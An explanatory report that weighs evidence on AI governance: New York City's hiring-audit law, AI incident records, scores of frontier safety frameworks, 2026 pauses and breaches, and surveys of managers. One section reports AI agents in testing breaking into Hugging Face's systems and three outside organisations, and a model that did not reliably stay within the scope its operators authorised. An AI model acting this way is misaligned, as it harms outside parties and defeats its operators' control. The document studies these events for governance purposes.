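By November 2024 there were more audits to study, but their quality had improved little. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find. These covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Many audits also lacked data on applicants' sex or race, which can change the result. In the example above, suppose another 50 applicants left their sex blank and the software advanced ten of them. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate would fall to 50/150, or 33 per cent, and the impact ratio to 0.67. If all 50 were men, the two rates would be equal. Some employers and auditors also replaced each old audit with the new one, which makes it hard to see whether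 a tool has improved.

#### Who checks the employers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, a New York State Comptroller review covering July 2023 to June 2025 called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the department found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. The department otherwise relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' calls to the city's hotline about hiring software never reached the department. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the department received very few complaints and had not tested its system for receiving them.

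The low number of complaints is weak evidence of how employers behaved. A candidate who doesn't know that software rejected her cannot complain about it, and one who does know may not manage to file a complaint.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since gained staff and money. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans for 71 new positions, on top of a staff of 450, and for a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. In October 2026 the department also proposed a rule to stop companies from avoiding liability under consumer law by blaming their technology. The largest settlement WilmerHale describes, $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash, concerned workers' pay, not hiring software. The city has a similar weakness in its own use of AI. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for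 improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city relies on agencies to report their own tools, and some of its risk assessments are voluntary.

#### Whether the law reduced discrimination

*Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot know whether New York City's law on AI hiring tools is reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor. The law has changed some employers' behaviour. One told the researchers that it used AI hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also describes employers avoiding the tools. But candidates benefit only if the recruiters who replace the software are fairer, and no law requires audits of recruiters.

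New York's law is a poor test of whether bias audits make hiring fairer, because so few employers have shown that they carried one out. Employers decided for themselves whether the law covered them, and a duty to publish apparently works badly under that condition, which the law did test well. If employers had reported their selection rates to one public register for a year before the law and every year after it, researchers could have compared the change in New York with the change in nearby cities. The law created no such register.

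### Records of AI incidents

Incident records come closer to measuring harm. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) searched 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, for evidence of the monitoring, reporting and other safeguards that three sets of rules call for. In 77.1 per cent of the incidents, it found no evidence of the monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. In 57.5 per cent, someone withdrew or suspended the system, typically after the harm had happened and outsiders had objected.

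The organisation's own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Of those 24, 87.5 per cent met the Act's monitoring requirement at least partly, compared with 5.3 per cent of the incidents that journalists, users and other outsiders found.

Part of this gap comes from the method. The researchers judged whether an organisation had been monitoring its system by keywords in the reports and by how the incident came to light, so an incident caught by internal monitoring was by definition more likely to count as evidence of monitoring. A second comparison, with the American NIST framework, gives a smaller gap of 95.8 to 58.1 per cent, though it also includes a monitoring test. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that 24 cases is a small number, and that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in other ways. The study doesn't measure whether incidents caught internally hurt fewer people,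 so it doesn't show that compliance reduces harm.

Public records also tend to miss successful governance. Suppose two insurers each have 50 faults in a year. One monitors its agent and quietly fixes 45 of them before a customer notices, while the other fixes none. If outsiders report all the remaining faults, the database gains five incidents from the first insurer and 50 from the second. It lists all 55 as found by outsiders and omits the 45 that monitoring caught.

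Figures about victims alone have a related flaw. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) repeats a finding that 68 per cent of organisations that had suffered a security breach had no AI governance policy. This means little without the same figure for organisations that had not suffered a breach. If 68 per cent of those also lack a policy, breaches are equally common with and without one. If only 40 per cent lack one, the odds of a breach are about three times as high without a policy, although size, industry and security spending could still explain the difference.

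Totals over time are also hard to interpret. The same source reports 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. Companies used far more AI in 2025, and journalists paid it more attention, so the number could rise even if each system became safer. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that organisations define, classify and report incidents differently, which limits comparison between them.

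### Promises by frontier AI developers

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve of the companies that build the most capable models published frontier safety frameworks, which set out in advance how they will handle catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Six others that had made the same commitment did not publish one. A good framework works much like the insurer's indicators. If a model passes a stated level of capability, the company must have safeguards of a stated strength or stop developing or releasing it.

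Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored these twelve documents for SaferAI, a non-profit, on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored zero on a criterion it didn't mention and 100 per cent on one it met to the highest standard. Definite commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 per cent.

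| Part of risk management | Median score | Best company | Best answers of all companies combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Treating them | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% | 54% |

The last column shows what a company could score by copying the best existing answer to every criterion. The overall figure is three times the median, so closing many of the gaps is not technically hard. The difference is largest in governance, where companies can borrow from older industries.

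The companies were weakest in areas that matter to enterprise risk management. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. On paper, most of them therefore lack much of the second and third lines. Almost none described a way to look for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet.

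Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young industry, and that they judged documents rather than conduct. A company may be more or less careful than its documents suggest. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results it had promised in its framework. It had also included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but left them out of the final version. Grok 4, released between the two versions, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. If xAI had kept those thresholds, outsiders could have asked what it did when Grok 4 exceeded them.

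The ratings also involve judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. More fundamentally, nobody has shown that companies with higher scores cause less harm. With only twelve companies and few serious incidents, this would be hard to show even if it were true.

California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large AI developer violates its own framework. This should make companies take the commitments in their frameworks more seriously. It could also lead them to promise less, in vaguer terms, because a breach of a promise to act "as appropriate" is hard to prove.

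### Pauses, breaches and a looser policy

Several events in 2026 tested these arrangements. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, as reported in Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In both cases the harm happened during testing, which is meant to be a safeguard.

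These two companies had the best frameworks in SaferAI's assessment, so a good framework document doesn't prevent serious incidents. The frameworks may still have helped. Both companies build unusually capable agents and probably test them more than most, and both reported what went wrong. A developer with a poor framework might have had a similar breach without noticing.

Incidents and safety tests changed OpenAI's decisions in 2026. The company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*), and paused training again in September after further incidents. It then shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that in internal safety tests the model did not reliably stay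 within the scope its operators had authorised.

The shelved release is better evidence than the pauses that governance changes what firms do. A company that stops after a public breach may be responding to bad publicity, and one with no framework might have done the same. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before release, apparently because of a test result, at a considerable cost in delayed sales. Even so, its executives had just been through two pauses and had good reason to fear another incident. Outsiders could credit a threshold with the decision only if they knew that the company had set it before the test and would have released the model on a better result.

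Anthropic had moved the other way in February, when it replaced the policy that SaferAI had scored. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under the new policy it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, 2026, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). One reasonable argument for the change is that if one developer stops while its rivals carry on, a less careful one may still build the dangerous model. But if every developer measures its caution against the others', all of them can become less cautious together without any seeming reckless. Stelling and colleagues had already warned about this problem in frameworks that judge risk relative to competitors. Similarly, an insurer that raised its hourly cap whenever a rival paid claims faster would no longer be basing the cap on its own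 risk tolerance.

Even after the pledge changed, Anthropic suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). So a company can pause without a firm promise to do so, and it can rewrite a promise that has become hard to keep. The main value of a written commitment may be that outsiders can see when it changes.

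### Surveys of managers

Surveys give the most favourable results. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) reports that organisations with clear accountability for AI outcomes are more than three times as likely as others to claim an "established" return on their AI investment. KPMG, which sells advice on AI and its governance, says the quarterly series covers 2,131 senior leaders in 20 countries, territories and jurisdictions.

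The threefold difference in reported returns between organisations with and without clear accountability is based on low rates. In KPMG's *Growing adoption signals progress as cost visibility and accountability drive AI value* (2026), only 7 per cent of leaders report an established return. If half of all the organisations surveyed had clear accountability and the ratio were exactly three, the rates would be 10.5 per cent with it and 3.5 per cent without, so about nine in ten organisations with clear accountability would still not report an established return.

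The same people also answered both questions, which can produce such a ratio even if accountability has no effect. Suppose a fifth of leaders are optimistic about their own companies, and 90 per cent of these optimists say accountability is clear while 25 per cent report an established return. Among the other leaders, 30 per cent say accountability is clear and 2.5 per cent report an established return. Within each group, the two answers are unrelated. Overall, 7 per cent of leaders would report an established return, as in the survey. The rate would be about 12 per cent among those who say accountability is clear and 3 per cent among the rest, a ratio of nearly four.

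The survey also does not show whether clear accountability or financial success came first. Executives want to take charge of projects that make money, so success may produce clear accountability. Good management may also produce both.

A second KPMG survey has similar limits. *AI trust and governance emerge as competitive edge* (KPMG, 2026) covers more than 1,750 senior leaders in 20 countries and finds that organisations reporting stronger performance are more likely to have built governance into their work. *KPMG Flags AI's Enterprise Execution Gap* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the survey took place in February and that 14 per cent of organisations rated themselves as top performers compared with their peers. Only 28 per cent tracked operational or revenue outcomes linked to trusted AI, so most leaders had no such figures to base their answers on.

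More importantly, neither return on investment nor share price measures harm. Researchers could at least ask companies how many wrong decisions a system made last year, how they know, and how many customers they compensated. Many companies would have to say they don't know, which would be useful to learn.

### What a convincing study would need

A convincing study would need a comparison group, outcomes chosen in advance, and reports of near misses as well as losses. It might also need a large sample. Suppose a set of controls halves the rate of wrong payments by the insurer's claims agent, from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 9,400 checked claims in each group. At $12 a claim, the checks would cost about $113,000 per group.

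The claims must come from many insurers. With only one insurer in each group, any difference in their customers, staff or software could explain the result. Ideally, researchers would recruit several dozen insurers and choose at random which adopt the controls this year and which adopt them next year, so that all of them eventually get the controls. It would be wrong to leave an agent without its hourly cap for the sake of a study, but researchers could test controls whose value is uncertain, such as a second reviewer or monthly reports to the board.

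Researchers should publish their list of outcomes before the study begins. Otherwise, if errors don't fall, they may be tempted to report instead that staff feel more confident. For the insurer, the list might include money paid wrongly, honest claims delayed for more than ten days, and the time it takes to stop the agent in an unannounced drill.

Large failures are too rare to study directly. The insurer's risk team expects one in about 3 per cent of years. To show that governance halves this rate, researchers would need roughly 1,500 years of operation in each group, or 50 insurers per group observed for 30 years. Near misses are more practical to study. If 30 per cent of insurers have one in a typical year and governance halves that figure, about 120 years of operation in each group are enough, which would take the same insurers under three years. Using near misses as a substitute assumes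 that whatever prevents them also prevents large failures, which is likely when the two share a cause but not certain.

Reports of near misses can mislead because good governance makes people report more of them. Suppose new controls cut an insurer's near misses from 20 a year to ten, and raise the share that staff report from 20 to 80 per cent. Reports double from four to eight, and a careless reader would conclude that the controls had made matters worse. To avoid this, the researchers could submit the same fake claims to every insurer and count how many the agent pays. They would also need every insurer to use the same definition of a near miss.

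Singapore may soon offer a natural experiment, because the MAS guidelines will apply to all its insurers. Researchers could compare errors at these insurers with errors at similar insurers elsewhere, provided that counting starts in both places before the first duties begin in October 2027. Some institutions will comply early, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

There are too few frontier developers for this kind of comparison. Developers could instead publish a complete record of each threshold, the date they set it, every test result that crossed it and what they did next, including the times they went ahead anyway. An outside auditor would have to confirm that nothing was missing. The record would also include the reason for any change to a threshold, which Stelling and colleagues found lacking in several revised frameworks. Outsiders would learn much more from knowing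 that a developer had crossed its thresholds 20 times and changed its plans in 15 of those cases than from a single well-publicised pause.
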